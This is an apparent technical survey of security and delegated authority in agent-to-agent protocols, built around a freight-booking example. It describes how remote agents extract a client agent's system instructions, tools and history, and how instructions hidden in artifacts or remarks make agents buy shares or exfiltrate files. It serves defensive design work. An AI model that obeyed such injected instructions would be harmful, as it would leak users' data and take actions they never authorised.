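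In the first test, the user asked for news about the AI market, and the client passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant asked harmless-looking follow-up questions. The client answered them and gradually revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The client's activity log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer.

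In the second test, the research assistant sent extra instructions along with its work, and the client used its own trading tool to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The attacker already knew which tools the client had, which is the kind of information the first test extracted. The user still received the news summary in both tests. The researchers could see the intermediate steps because they used a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have hidden them.

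Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in A2A, and it had not seen the attack outside its own tests. The tests show that such an attack can work against a client that can trade without asking anyone, but the post gives no success rate.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, August 2026) reports what the security company Pillar Security calls the first real case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Pillar's researchers found the weakness in automation around the public code of Google's Agent Development Kit. That automation served a single project, so the case provides little evidence about attacks between companies.

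A2A's "input required" state is an ordinary way to hold such a conversation. The broker's agent can ask what the pallets weigh, when the goods must arrive, and then how much the retailer is willing to pay. A purchasing agent that answers the last question can expect a quote just under EUR 5,000. A filter that looks for suspicious text would have little to detect, because none of these questions contains a hidden instruction and a human broker might ask all of them.

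Unit 42 argues that MCP servers cannot attack in this way because they generally handle each call separately, without memory or a model of their own. That is true of simple tools, but not of an MCP server with an agent behind it.

### Instructions inside an artifact

If the client's model reads the results of a task, a single reply may be enough for an attack. When the broker's agent returns a booking confirmation, the purchasing agent's software puts the text into its model's context, next to the retailer's own instructions, so that the model can check the price and decide what to do next. If the text contains an instruction to attach the retailer's contracts with other carriers to the next message, the model may follow it, fetching the contracts from the retailer's document store and sending them to the broker.

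The broker did not need access to the document store, because the purchasing agent used its own access. The damage an artifact can do therefore depends mainly on which tools the client's model can use after reading it.

Zheng and colleagues describe the same pattern in an attack on MCP reported by the security company Snyk. An agent used one server to open a web page containing a hidden instruction, used a second to read a local file, and then sent the file's contents out through the first. Each call was valid by itself, but Zheng and colleagues point out that no component was responsible for enforcing the rule that text from the network must not authorise reading a file and sending it away. They found 30 failures that appeared only when protocols or servers were combined, and none of the five protocols specifies who must prevent them. Their example does not use A2A, but an A2A artifact can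 easily carry the hidden instruction instead of a web page.

The harmful text may originate upstream of the broker. If a carrier types an instruction into the remarks on a booking and the broker's agent copies the remarks into its artifact, the broker delivers the attack even if it is honest. A signature on the artifact would prove only that the broker sent it.

### Defences for traffic between agents

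Unit 42 recommends four defences against session smuggling but did not test any of them. One is signed agent cards, although Unit 42 notes that these do not help once someone has subverted a trusted agent. Another is to show users what their agent is doing while it works. That could help a user who is watching, but people delegate shipments so that they do not have to watch them.

With human approval, ordinary code pauses the client before a sensitive action and asks a person to approve it through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. This would very likely have stopped the share purchase, because it works even if the model is completely fooled. It would not have stopped the leak in the first test unless the client also needed approval to answer questions. If staff had to approve every answer, delegating the shipment would save them little work.

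Unit 42 calls the last defence context grounding. The client records the purpose of the original request and ends the session if the remote agent's messages drift too far from it. This check might well catch an order to buy shares when the request was for news, but it could miss a question about the retailer's budget during a freight booking, because that question is on topic. If a language model does the checking, it has to read the same hostile text and could be manipulated by it too.

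Published measurements mostly cover related problems. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Nvidia's filter stopped few of the hidden scripts in artifacts, but it was not on the connection between the agents, and a filter placed there might do better. The SECCARD tests covered only agent cards, which are short and change rarely, so their detection rates may not apply to long conversations or freight documents.

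Until there are better measurements, the retailer can rely more on limiting what a successful injection could do than on detecting it. One way is to have a model without any tools read the booking confirmation and fill in a few fixed fields, such as the carrier, the price and the booking number. Ordinary code checks that the price is below EUR 5,000, and the model that plans the next steps sees only those fields. As long as none of the fields accepts free text, an instruction in the remarks never reaches a model that could act on it.

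A false price or bank account number would still get through if it had the right format, so the retailer would have to check payment details against its contract. The method also suits freight better than research, because a waybill has predictable fields while a written market analysis is all free text.

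## Whose authority a request carries after several handovers

When the broker's agent asks the customs agent to file a declaration, the customs agent can check that the request comes from the broker, but not whether the retailer asked for anything. The broker's agent may be passing on a genuine order, or it may have mixed up two customers, followed an instruction hidden in a carrier's rate sheet, or invented the request. The customs agent receives the same valid credential in every case.

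### Delegation, impersonation and the confused deputy

A program can act for a principal by delegation or by impersonation. Under *delegation*, it keeps its own identity and also shows whom it acts for, so the customs agent would see "the broker, on behalf of the retailer". Under *impersonation*, it presents itself as the principal, so the customs agent would see only "the retailer". A program that logs in with a customer's password is impersonating the customer.

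A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Suppose the customs firm lets the broker's agent change any declaration that the broker has filed. A competitor of the retailer, also a customer of the broker, asks the broker's agent to change the delivery address on the retailer's declaration. The competitor has no account with the customs firm, so it could not make the change itself. But if the broker's agent does not check who owns the declaration, it sends the change with its own credential, and the customs agent accepts it. This requires no stolen credential or forged signature. Prompt injection can cause it, but so can a missing check in ordinary code.

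### Why the retailer's identity stops at the broker

This happens because the A2A Protocol specification treats agents as ordinary business applications and leaves identity to the web protocols underneath. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a copy of the protocol's guide for companies, states that A2A messages do not carry the identity of the user or client directly. The retailer sends its credential in the header of its web request, and the broker's server checks it there. When the broker's agent then contacts the customs agent, it makes a new request with its own credential in the header. Lotfi and colleagues call the result multi-hop identity loss.

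This design works well for a single hop, since a company can use its existing login systems even if they don't support A2A. The retailer could also write its name in the message, but anyone else could write the same name. Without a signature, the customs agent could verify only that the broker's agent had sent it.

Companies that need to know who is making a request have had to add a way to do this themselves. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how Eon, a cloud data company, did so for its assistant, Buzz. Buzz answers questions from a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. About twenty of its specialised agents run inside one service, but Eon needed A2A for an agent that holds production credentials Buzz should not have, another that changes on a different schedule,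 and agents that customers may want to build and connect themselves.

The right answer from Buzz can depend on who asks, because teams and regions may define a term such as "active customer" differently. Without the user's identity, the remote agent would answer as a general service account. Eon's engineers therefore wrote the application, user and session into A2A's context identifier, where the remote agent reads them. The agent then opens the data catalogue with that user's access token, so the user's normal permissions apply.

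Schifter warns that this works because Eon runs both ends. Version 1.0 of A2A discourages clients from making up context identifiers unless they know how the server will treat them. The identifier alone also doesn't prove who the user is, since a client could put another user's name in it. Eon can also check the user's token, but the customs firm has no token from the retailer. Schifter would choose A2A again but wants the specification to include a proper place to state who is asking.

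### Asking for permission in the middle of a task

A2A does let an agent ask for authority it lacks. The specification gives the examples of an agent that needs an access token to call another service and one that needs a person's approval before a destructive action. In the freight example, the customs agent may need the retailer's consent before it files in the retailer's name. The request then climbs the chain:

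1. The customs agent sets its task to the state "authorisation required", which the protocol writes as TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED. It must normally attach a message explaining what it needs.
2. The broker's agent cannot give the retailer's consent, so it sets its own task with the retailer to the same state and attaches its own explanation.
3. The purchasing agent asks a member of the retailer's staff.
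4. The employee approves. The credential goes to the agent that needs it by a route outside A2A, unless the firms have agreed to send it in the messages.
5. The customs agent may resume work as soon as it has the credential. The purchasing agent may not notice unless it is following the task.

The employee sees a request that appears to come from the purchasing agent or the broker. The explanation is free text, and the broker's agent wrote the version that reached the retailer. No required field names the customs firm or shows how many agents are in between. A dishonest broker could even invent the customs agent's request. According to AGNTCY, the specification also deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers and how long it lasts.

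In the attack that Lotfi and colleagues describe, an agent further down the chain makes a genuine request for a credential, and an intermediary that the attacker controls passes the request up. The user approves, believing that a trusted agent needs the credential. The intermediary can then keep the credential as it passes through and reuse it later. The issuing service cannot detect this because A2A does not provide it with the identity of whoever started the chain or of the agent that needs access.

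To guard against this, the specification recommends that the agent needing the credential receive it directly, over a secure channel such as HTTPS. If firms send credentials through A2A messages instead, the specification recommends binding each one to the agent that asked for it and encrypting sensitive ones so that the agents in between cannot read them.

Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can enforce these safeguards in a longer chain, because A2A never identifies the agent that originated the request. The retailer needs the customs agent's public key to encrypt a credential for that agent, but the broker's request has no standard field for the key. If the broker adds a key to the explanation, that key may be the broker's own.

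This is a strong objection to the protocol's text, but careful firms can partly work around the gap. For example, the customs firm could run its own approval page so that the employee deals with the firm directly. However, the broker could still replace the link to that page, and the employee may not know the right web address for a firm the retailer has never dealt with.

Lotfi and colleagues propose closing the gap in the protocol itself by having every authorisation request carry a signed record of who started the chain and who has joined it since. The A2A project has also begun to experiment with its *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), published in May, which uses a standard for presenting verifiable credentials. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) had discussed a similar approach in April.

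### Testing a signed record on a medical claim

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a system that carries a record of the original authority, then attacked the system. In their example, a medical bill is reimbursed in four steps. A client program starts the request, a patient's agent writes the authorisation, a hospital's agent validates the claim, and an insurer's agent decides whether to pay. The data were synthetic, and all four participants were given the path in advance.

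The researchers compared four versions of the system, each with one more layer than the last.

| Version | What it adds | What the receiver can check | Median processing time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing (plain A2A) | Only what the application itself checks | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed description of the direct caller, using the Secure Passport extension | Who is calling now | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
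| C2 | A record of the authorisation and its path, protected with a shared key | What the patient's agent authorised, through whom and until when | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A new signature on each request | That this caller sent this text and data to this receiver | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The insurer needs both C2 and C3, because a valid record of the authorisation does not show who is presenting it, and the hospital's signature on a request does not show that the patient authorised the payment. The insurer's agent also checks that the record and the signed request match, for instance that the request's receiver is the last participant on the authorised path. If any check fails, the request never reaches the software that decides on payment.

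The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. These included posing as another sender, changing the text, changing the amount or beneficiary, adding a participant to the path, and resending an old request. Each request and each authorisation has its own one-time number, so the receiver recognises a copy.

The successful attack added permission to approve reimbursements to the permissions the patient's agent had passed to the hospital. The software compared the names on the path but not the permissions at each step. The test covered one component in isolation, so it does not show that an outsider without the shared key could have obtained a payment.

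Donno and colleagues also ran five of the attacks 100 times each. The system rejected all 500 attempts and accepted all 400 legitimate requests. The repetitions add little because the checks are deterministic, and the researchers do not present the results as detection rates for other attacks.

The full system took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a language model call that often takes a second or more. In 5 per cent of runs it took more than 13.2 milliseconds. The data sent grew to 3.87 kilobytes, about seven and a half times the plain version but still small. These figures exclude network time and permanent storage. The prototype keeps its list of used one-time numbers in memory and loses it when the program restarts, so a real insurer would need more durable storage.

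### How EUR 120 became EUR 9,000

In a separate test, the hospital's agent was dishonest. The record in C2 relies on an HMAC, a short code that a program computes from a text and a secret key. If *E* is the record and *K* the key, the code is

*τ* = HMAC_*K*(*E*).

A receiver that has *K* recomputes the code and compares it with the one it received. An outsider who changes the record cannot produce a matching code. But an HMAC uses the same key for checking and creating, so anyone who can check a record can also write one. A digital signature avoids this weakness because the public key can only be used for checking.

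In the prototype, all the components that create or check records share one key. The hospital's agent has it because it must add its own step to the path. It used the key as follows:

1. It received an authorisation for at most EUR 120 and changed the amount to EUR 9,000.
2. It computed the hash of the changed authorisation and put it in the record in place of the old one.
3. It added its own, genuine handover to the insurer and computed a new code with *K*.
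4. It signed a new request with its own private key and sent it.

The request passed every check. The hospital had sent it, the path was the expected one, the hash matched the authorisation, and the code came from someone who had *K*. None of these checks showed that the amount was still the one the patient's agent had written. If the patient's agent had signed the authorisation with its own private key, the hospital could have read the signature but not replaced it.

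In freight, if a group of brokers and customs firms shared one key for delegation records, any member could likewise rewrite the orders of any customer whose records it handled.

### Exchanging tokens at each hop

The closest existing standard is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, or RFC 8693, in which a program gives a login server one token and receives another. The new token can name both the principal and the agent acting for it. A token for the customs agent might contain these fields:

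```json
{
  "sub": "retailer",
  "aud": "customs-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "broker-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here "sub" is the principal, "aud" is the intended recipient, the outer "act" is the agent now acting, and the inner "act" is the agent that acted before it. Under RFC 8693, recipients must base access decisions on the principal and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information that doesn't affect those decisions.

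Researchers disagree about how much of the delegation chain token exchange records. Prakash (2026) writes in *AIP* that it leaves no record of the original chain, while Dalugoda (2026) notes in *HDP* that nested "act" fields can represent one. The nested fields list the earlier agents, but the list doesn't include the retailer's signature, and only the server that issued the latest token vouches for it. The customs firm therefore has to trust that server, and three companies with three login servers need an agreement in advance. The server must also be reachable at every handover.

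*Identity Propagation Context for Multi-Hop Delegation in OAuth 2.0 Environments* (Sharma, 2026), a draft by an engineer at Ericsson, proposes extending this across company boundaries. Each organisation would check the previous signature and sign the identity information again before passing it on. If the customs agent can check only the newest signature, though, it still depends on the broker's honesty.

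Lotfi and colleagues want credentials in such chains to be *sender-constrained*, meaning that each token is bound to its holder's key. DPoP, an OAuth standard, does this with a fresh signature on each request, and mutual TLS does it with the client's certificate. Either would stop the intermediary in their attack from using a credential meant for another agent, but neither would have stopped the hospital, which used its own key throughout.

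### Keeping the original signature

Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) keeps the first signature all the way down the chain. The issuer signs a token that identifies the person who gave the authorisation and states its purpose in plain language, along with an expiry time. Each agent then adds a numbered record of what it is about to do. If *σ* is the first signature and *h*₁ to *h*ₙ₋₁ are the earlier records with their own signatures, the signature on record *n* covers

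[*σ*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ₋₁, *h*ₙ].

Changing an earlier record breaks its signature and all later ones. A token with ten hops takes about 4 to 8 kilobytes, and a recipient can check it in under 2 milliseconds without contacting anyone.

However, version 0.1 uses the issuer's key for every signature. A record therefore shows that the issuer registered a hop, but not that the named agent made it. This is a serious problem between organisations. If the retailer gave its private key to the broker, the broker could rewrite the whole token, much as the hospital did. Without the key, the broker would have to ask the retailer to sign every new hop. Dalugoda plans separate keys for version 0.2.

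Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) already gives each agent its own key. The first block of an AIP token sets out the permitted actions, a budget and the number of handovers allowed. Each agent that passes on the work adds a signed block, which can only keep or narrow those limits. In the reimbursement case, the insurer would still see the EUR 120 limit in an earlier block and reject a claim for EUR 9,000. AIP specifies where the token goes in an A2A task, so A2A's core protocol would not have to change.

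In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attacks, 100 of each of six kinds. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the kinds but missed excess handovers and handovers without a stated purpose. Ordinary tokens have no rules about either, so the comparison favours AIP by design. AIP checks only that the purpose is not blank, so an agent can state a false one. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of the total 2.75 seconds. These tests ran on one computer, and Prakash still wants to validate the connection to A2A in real work between companies.

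Donno and colleagues compare their system with an earlier proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025). That proposal concentrates on the handover from a person to an agent, and Donno and colleagues judge that it only partly covers longer chains. They also point to Lineage (Stefanescu and Aciobanitei, 2026), which extends User-Managed Access, a standard based on OAuth. In Lineage, the server that holds the data controls the delegation chain and refuses a hop that asks for wider permissions than the one before. If the customs agent needed an invoice from the retailer's document store, the retailer's server could make that check.

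| Remedy | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves open | What later parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | An agent claims a principal without the login server's agreement | The server itself vouches for a false chain | The principal and any agents the token lists |
| Sender-constrained token | Someone reuses a copied or forwarded credential | The rightful holder makes a false claim | Nothing more about earlier firms |
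| Origin signature | An intermediary changes the original terms | An intermediary attaches the terms to the wrong request | Everything the principal signed |
| Signed statement per hop, with separate keys | An intermediary forges another agent's handover | Agents in the chain collude | Every agent that signed |
| South and colleagues | An agent acts without a person's authorisation | Some attacks on longer chains | The person and the authorised agent |
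| HDP 0.1 | Someone without the issuer's key changes the record, or reuses it in another session | An agent with the issuer's key rewrites the record | The person's identifier, the purpose and every recorded step |
| AIP | An agent widens its permissions or adds too many handovers | A thief uses a copied token before it expires | Each agent's identity, permissions and stated purpose |
| Lineage | An agent widens its permissions | An agent misuses permissions it really has | The server that holds the data sees the chain |

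### What the customs agent needs to see

Evidence that is easier to check often reveals more. If the retailer signed its whole order as one document, the customs firm would see a shipping budget it doesn't need. A full list of hops could also reveal trade relationships that the broker wants to keep private. HDP lets an agent remove the person's details from a token before forwarding it, but this invalidates the first signature, so the next firm can use the token only for audit. Selective disclosure would suit this case better because the retailer's signature would remain valid.

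Even a complete and valid chain does not rule out a confused deputy. The broker's agent may hold authorisations from both the retailer and its competitor. If it attaches the retailer's authorisation to the competitor's request, all the signatures are still correct. Dalugoda similarly acknowledges that an agent that has followed an injected instruction can add a genuine record with a misleading summary. The authorisation therefore has to identify the particular shipment and action, so that ordinary code at the customs firm can compare it with the request.

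For the freight example, a short mandate would probably be enough. The retailer signs a statement permitting one customs filing for one shipment until a certain date, and leaves out the EUR 5,000. The broker's agent forwards the statement unchanged and signs its own request separately. This resembles the written authority that importers already give customs firms to file in their name. The customs firm would still have to get the retailer's public key from a source other than the broker.

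## Agreeing what a delegated agent may do

A signed mandate for one customs filing helps the customs firm only if its software can check whether a request falls within the mandate. The retailer could also validly sign an instruction such as "sort out customs, but keep it cheap", which no program can enforce. Someone has to turn the retailer's wishes into precise limits. No firm in the chain should pass on more authority than it received.

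### Skills, permissions and instructions

A *skill* is what an agent claims it can do, a *permission* is what it is allowed to do, and an *instruction* is what someone asks it to do. The broker's card might list sea freight, air freight and customs clearance. The retailer permits the broker to book sea freight for one order, and the purchasing agent asks for the cheapest sailing before Friday.

Problems arise when organisations confuse an agent's skills, its permissions and what it was meant to do. The broker's agent may be skilled in air freight, but that does not permit it to book a flight for the retailer. If its token also covers cancellations, it has a permission that nobody meant it to use. An instruction hidden in a carrier's rate sheet does the most harm when the broker's agent already has permission to carry it out.

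A2A connects the three only loosely. A card can list the scopes a client needs for each skill, but as AGNTCY points out, requests have no field for naming the skill the client wants. The broker's agent has to infer it from the message, so ordinary code in front of the model can't check the requested skill against the client's permissions.

### What A2A lets two agents settle

Negotiation in A2A mostly means that the remote agent's card lists what it supports and the client picks from the list.

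| Matter | How the agents settle it | If they don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats | The card lists the types the agent accepts and returns | The agent returns an error |
| Protocol version | The client names a version in each request | The agent returns an error, but it treats a missing version as 0.3 |
| Extensions | The card lists them, and the client names those it wants | The agent refuses a client that lacks a required extension and ignores an optional one it doesn't know |
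| Login scheme | The card lists the schemes the agent accepts | The agent rejects the request |

If the retailer uses an extension to carry its limits, a broker's agent that does not support the extension will ignore it and start work, so the limits will have no effect. The purchasing agent should therefore check that the broker's agent lists the extension on its card before sending the task.

A2A leaves authorization to each server, whose policy may depend on the skill, the action, the data or the token's scope. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)*, a server must return an error if the client lacks a permission, and it should indicate which permission or scope is missing. This helps an honest client request the right token, but two companies could still define "book freight" differently.

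### Authority that can only shrink

Let Scope(*i*) be the set of all actions that the agent at hop *i* may take. Attenuation means that for each hop *i*,

Scope(*i* + 1) ⊆ Scope(*i*).

An agent can delegate only actions it could have taken itself. If this holds at every hop, the last agent's scope lies within the first agent's, however long the chain is.

Suppose the retailer allows the broker to "book freight, at most EUR 5,000, until Friday", and the broker allows the customs agent to "file one declaration, fees at most EUR 300". This may not obey the rule, because filing a declaration is not literally booking freight. The retailer has to state what booking freight includes.

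| Limit | Broker's agent | Customs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Book a carrier, file declarations, pay the charges | File one declaration, pay its fees |
| Shipment | Order 4711 | Order 4711 |
| Amount | At most EUR 5,000 | At most EUR 300 |
| Time | Until Friday, 18:00 | Until Friday, 18:00 |

The rule holds because an action has to satisfy every row, and no row allows the customs agent more than it allows the broker's agent. A single row that allowed more would break the rule. If the broker let the customs agent work until Monday, that agent could file on Saturday, after the broker's own authority had run out, even with its much smaller amount.

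Checking only the path misses such changes. Suppose the broker permits the customs agent to "file and amend declarations for any of the retailer's orders". The path is still valid because the same three firms appear in the same order. The path also stayed valid when Donno and colleagues added a permission to one step of theirs. The customs agent has to compare the permissions as well as the names.

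Attenuation also does not protect a shared budget. If the broker lets the carrier charge up to EUR 5,000 and the customs agent up to EUR 300, each scope lies within the broker's, but together the two firms could spend EUR 5,300. Either the broker has to divide the budget among its subcontractors in advance, or one service has to count all the payments.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the macaroon, an access token that carries a list of restrictions called caveats. Its holder can attenuate it by adding a caveat, without contacting the service that issued it, but cannot remove one.

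Suppose the retailer runs a payment service that pays the bills for its shipments. The service has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon for order 4711. It computes a chain of HMACs, in which each code serves as the key for the next one:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 82")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 4711")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= EUR 5000")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time <= Friday 18:00")     broker receives s3
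s4 = HMAC(s3, "purpose = customs fees")
s5 = HMAC(s4, "amount <= EUR 300")        customs agent receives s5
```

A macaroon contains its identifier, the caveats in readable form and only the last code, *s*5. The customs agent can add another caveat by using *s*5 as a key. To remove the limit of EUR 300 it would need *s*4, and nobody knows a practical way to compute *s*4 from *s*5. It could delete the caveat from the list and keep *s*5, but the payment service would detect this, because it recomputes every code starting from *K* and compares the last one with the code it received.

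The service then checks every caveat against the request. The customs agent could add "amount <= EUR 9000", but the EUR 300 limit would still apply because all the caveats must hold. In the reimbursement test, the dishonest hospital could change EUR 120 to EUR 9,000 because it had the key to the whole record, whereas the holder of a macaroon has only the last code.

A limit on each payment does not prevent ten payments of EUR 300. But all macaroons derived from the same original share its identifier, so the payment service can keep one running total for order 4711 and stop paying at EUR 5,000, whichever firm asks for money.

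A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the retailer might require its approval system to confirm any payment above EUR 1,000. The broker's agent would then have to obtain that confirmation and send it with the macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation.

Only the service with the key *K* can verify a macaroon, which is the main drawback of using macaroons between organisations. The customs firm therefore cannot check the one it receives before doing the work, and finds out whether it is valid only when it claims its fee. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that avoids this. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use a copy unless a caveat ties it to something the thief lacks, such as a particular network address.

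Macaroons are not widely used either. Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, and *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post from the hosting company Fly.io, describes them as "more talked about than implemented". Fly.io uses them for its customers' tokens, which it both issues and checks.

### Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth normally expresses a scope as a short name, such as "payments". That is enough to separate payments from invoices, but not to permit one payment of EUR 45 to one merchant. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, the standard also known as RFC 9396, let a client describe the permission it wants as structured data. A request for the customs agent might look like this:

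```json
{
  "type": "customs_filing",
  "actions": ["file"],
  "identifier": "order-4711",
  "maxDeclarations": 1,
  "maxFees": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "300.00" }
}
```

The standard defines "type", "actions" and "identifier", along with fields for locations, kinds of data and privileges. Whoever designs the customs firm's interface must define the type "customs_filing" and its two limits. The login server requests the retailer's consent to these details and attaches them to the token it issues. The server must refuse a request with an unknown type or field, so if a developer misspells "maxFees", the request fails instead of going through without a limit.

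An object permits every combination of the values it lists, so one with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "invoices" and "declarations" permits all four combinations. If the customs agent should only read invoices and write declarations, the request needs two objects. Merging them would also let the agent change invoices.

The standard does not solve attenuation, because it has no general method for deciding whether one request asks for more than another. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn against comparing the objects directly, since "write" may include "read" in one company's interface but not in another's. For the customs firm, "file" might include the right to correct a declaration later. Each type needs its own comparison rules, and the broker's type for booking freight may have no fields in common with the customs firm's type.

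Companies also have to learn each other's types. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for clients to look up the definitions instead of arranging them separately with every partner. Servers would also report which details are missing from a request. This would help a purchasing agent that deals with many brokers, though the agent would still need code or a model to decide what to put in the fields.

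A broker can narrow a macaroon immediately without contacting anyone, whereas with OAuth it has to ask a login server for a narrower token. However, structured requests give a person something to approve and are part of a widely used standard. Madden describes combining the two approaches by using OAuth fields, such as scope and expiry time, as macaroon caveats.

### Turning a sentence into limits

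Both mechanisms enforce limits that someone has already written. But the retailer's employee types something like "get order 4711 to Oslo by Friday, and don't go over five thousand". A program or a person has to decide that the instruction covers customs fees but not a new insurance policy.

The simplest solution is a fixed policy, which the retailer's staff write once for all tasks. It might allow payments only to approved brokers and never above EUR 5,000. A hidden instruction cannot change it, and staff have time to review it carefully. But Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that a policy loose enough to permit every task is too loose to stop attacks, and that tailoring it to one task makes it too restrictive for the others.

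For each task, the Progent system has a language model read the user's request and a list of the agent's tools, then write a policy, which is a set of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which values. For the Oslo shipment, a rule might allow the booking tool only for order 4711. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks any they do not allow.

An agent often learns during the work what else it needs, so the model can propose new rules after a tool returns a result. That result may contain a prompt injection. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver checks whether

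*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

for the proposed policy *P*′. This is the attenuation rule again, applied to successive moments in one agent's work instead of successive agents. If the condition holds, Progent adopts the new policy. If not, someone has to approve it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading hidden instructions, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, another benchmark, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. The researchers also used AgentDojo to compare different settings for how Progent handles requests for wider permissions:

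| Setting | Wider permissions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No Progent | No limits | 39.9% |
| First policy only | Never, since the policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Automatic refusal | Refused every time | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Granted every time | 1.0% |
| Human review | A person decides, and also reviews the first policy | 0% |

The headline figure of 1.0 per cent comes from automatic approval, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. In that setting Progent accepts every proposal regardless of the solver's result, so most of the improvement comes from the model's first policy, which it writes before reading any outside text. The solver provides a guarantee for users who do review requests, but these results provide little evidence of how much that guarantee adds.

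The share of attacks that succeed without Progent also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Rules written by people cut successful attacks on ASB to zero, because a person can know in advance which tools to trust. A model that writes rules for choosing among remote agents would have the same difficulty with misleading agent cards.

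*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, for depending on handwritten policies that easily contain mistakes, and for an update mechanism that might loosen the rules in response to a hostile tool result. With the solver, the last problem arises only when someone approves the looser rules. The restriction to tool calls is more serious for A2A. The retailer's copy of Progent treats delegation as a call to a tool that sends the broker a message, and the important part of that call is free text. Progent can limit which broker receives the message, but not what the broker's agent does after reading it.

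Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a team of agents, with a coordinator and six specialists, and it stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded without it. But all the agents worked for the same user under a single policy. The researchers suggest separate policies for agents with different owners, which would be closer to the freight example, but they did not test this.

### Task-based access control

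AGNTCY's identity service also bases permissions on the agent's tools, but administrators write the rules. A rule names a tool, such as one for searching email, and allows it, denies it or requires approval. The service checks the rule at every call, so a change takes effect immediately, without waiting for a new token. If a call needs approval, a person gets a notification showing the agent making the call, the service it is calling and the tool it is trying to use.

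AGNTCY calls this task-based access control, although the current rules apply to an agent whatever task it is doing. The broker's agent would have the same permissions for a box of T-shirts as for a container of medicines. AGNTCY acknowledges this gap and proposes a credential tied to one A2A task, with named actions, a named resource and a short lifetime, but its service does not yet issue one. The IETF's draft *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (February 2026) similarly combines existing OAuth mechanisms to cover delegation chains and human oversight.

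Today's rules also work better for MCP than for A2A. An MCP request names the tool, while an A2A message might contain only the sentence "Please clear this shipment through customs". AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the skill, actions and resources it is requesting. The purchasing agent could declare the action "file" and the resource "order 4711", and the broker's server could reject any other work when the request arrives.

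Such a declaration may narrow what the client is allowed to do but must never widen it. If the server treated it as proof of permission, a client could gain authority by claiming it. The server must also compare the declaration with the work the agent starts. Even then, AGNTCY notes, nothing further down the chain can check an action against an objective written in ordinary prose. A person approving a request can consider "by Friday, and cheaply", but a server can enforce only the named action and resource.

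### Signed payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents pay on a user's behalf, including over A2A. It uses mandates, which are statements the user signs cryptographically. In the original design, a *cart mandate* approves one purchase at a stated price. An *intent mandate* lets the agent buy when the user is absent, on conditions the user has already set.

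A cart mandate largely avoids the translation problem, because the user approves the finished purchase instead of a description of it. The retailer's employee would see the carrier, the route and the price before signing. This suits a single freight booking, but someone has to be available when the offer arrives. An intent mandate removes that need, but somebody must again translate "cheaply, by Friday" into conditions. The signature proves that the employee agreed to those conditions, but the conditions may not match what the employee wanted.

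### An unexpected inspection

Suppose the carrier charges EUR 3,800, and on Thursday the customs office selects the shipment for an inspection that costs EUR 450. The customs agent may spend only EUR 300, so it cannot pay.

Under a fixed policy, the work stops unless staff foresaw such fees. They could set the limit at EUR 1,000, but then every customs agent could spend up to that much on every shipment. Progent's model could propose a higher limit, which the solver would flag for approval. AGNTCY's rules could require approval for the payment tool, though whoever approves it would need to see the amount as well as the tool's name. A cart mandate for the original fees would not cover the inspection, so the employee would have to sign another mandate.

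Under attenuation, it makes sense for each request to go to the nearest firm whose own scope covers it. The broker may spend EUR 5,000, and the carrier, the original fees and the inspection together cost at most EUR 4,550, so the broker can raise the customs agent's limit to EUR 750 without exceeding its own authority. Only a bill that took the total above EUR 5,000 would have to go to the retailer. The retailer's staff will see far fewer requests this way, but the retailer has to trust the broker to judge whether the inspection is genuine.

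### Permissions that are harmless only separately

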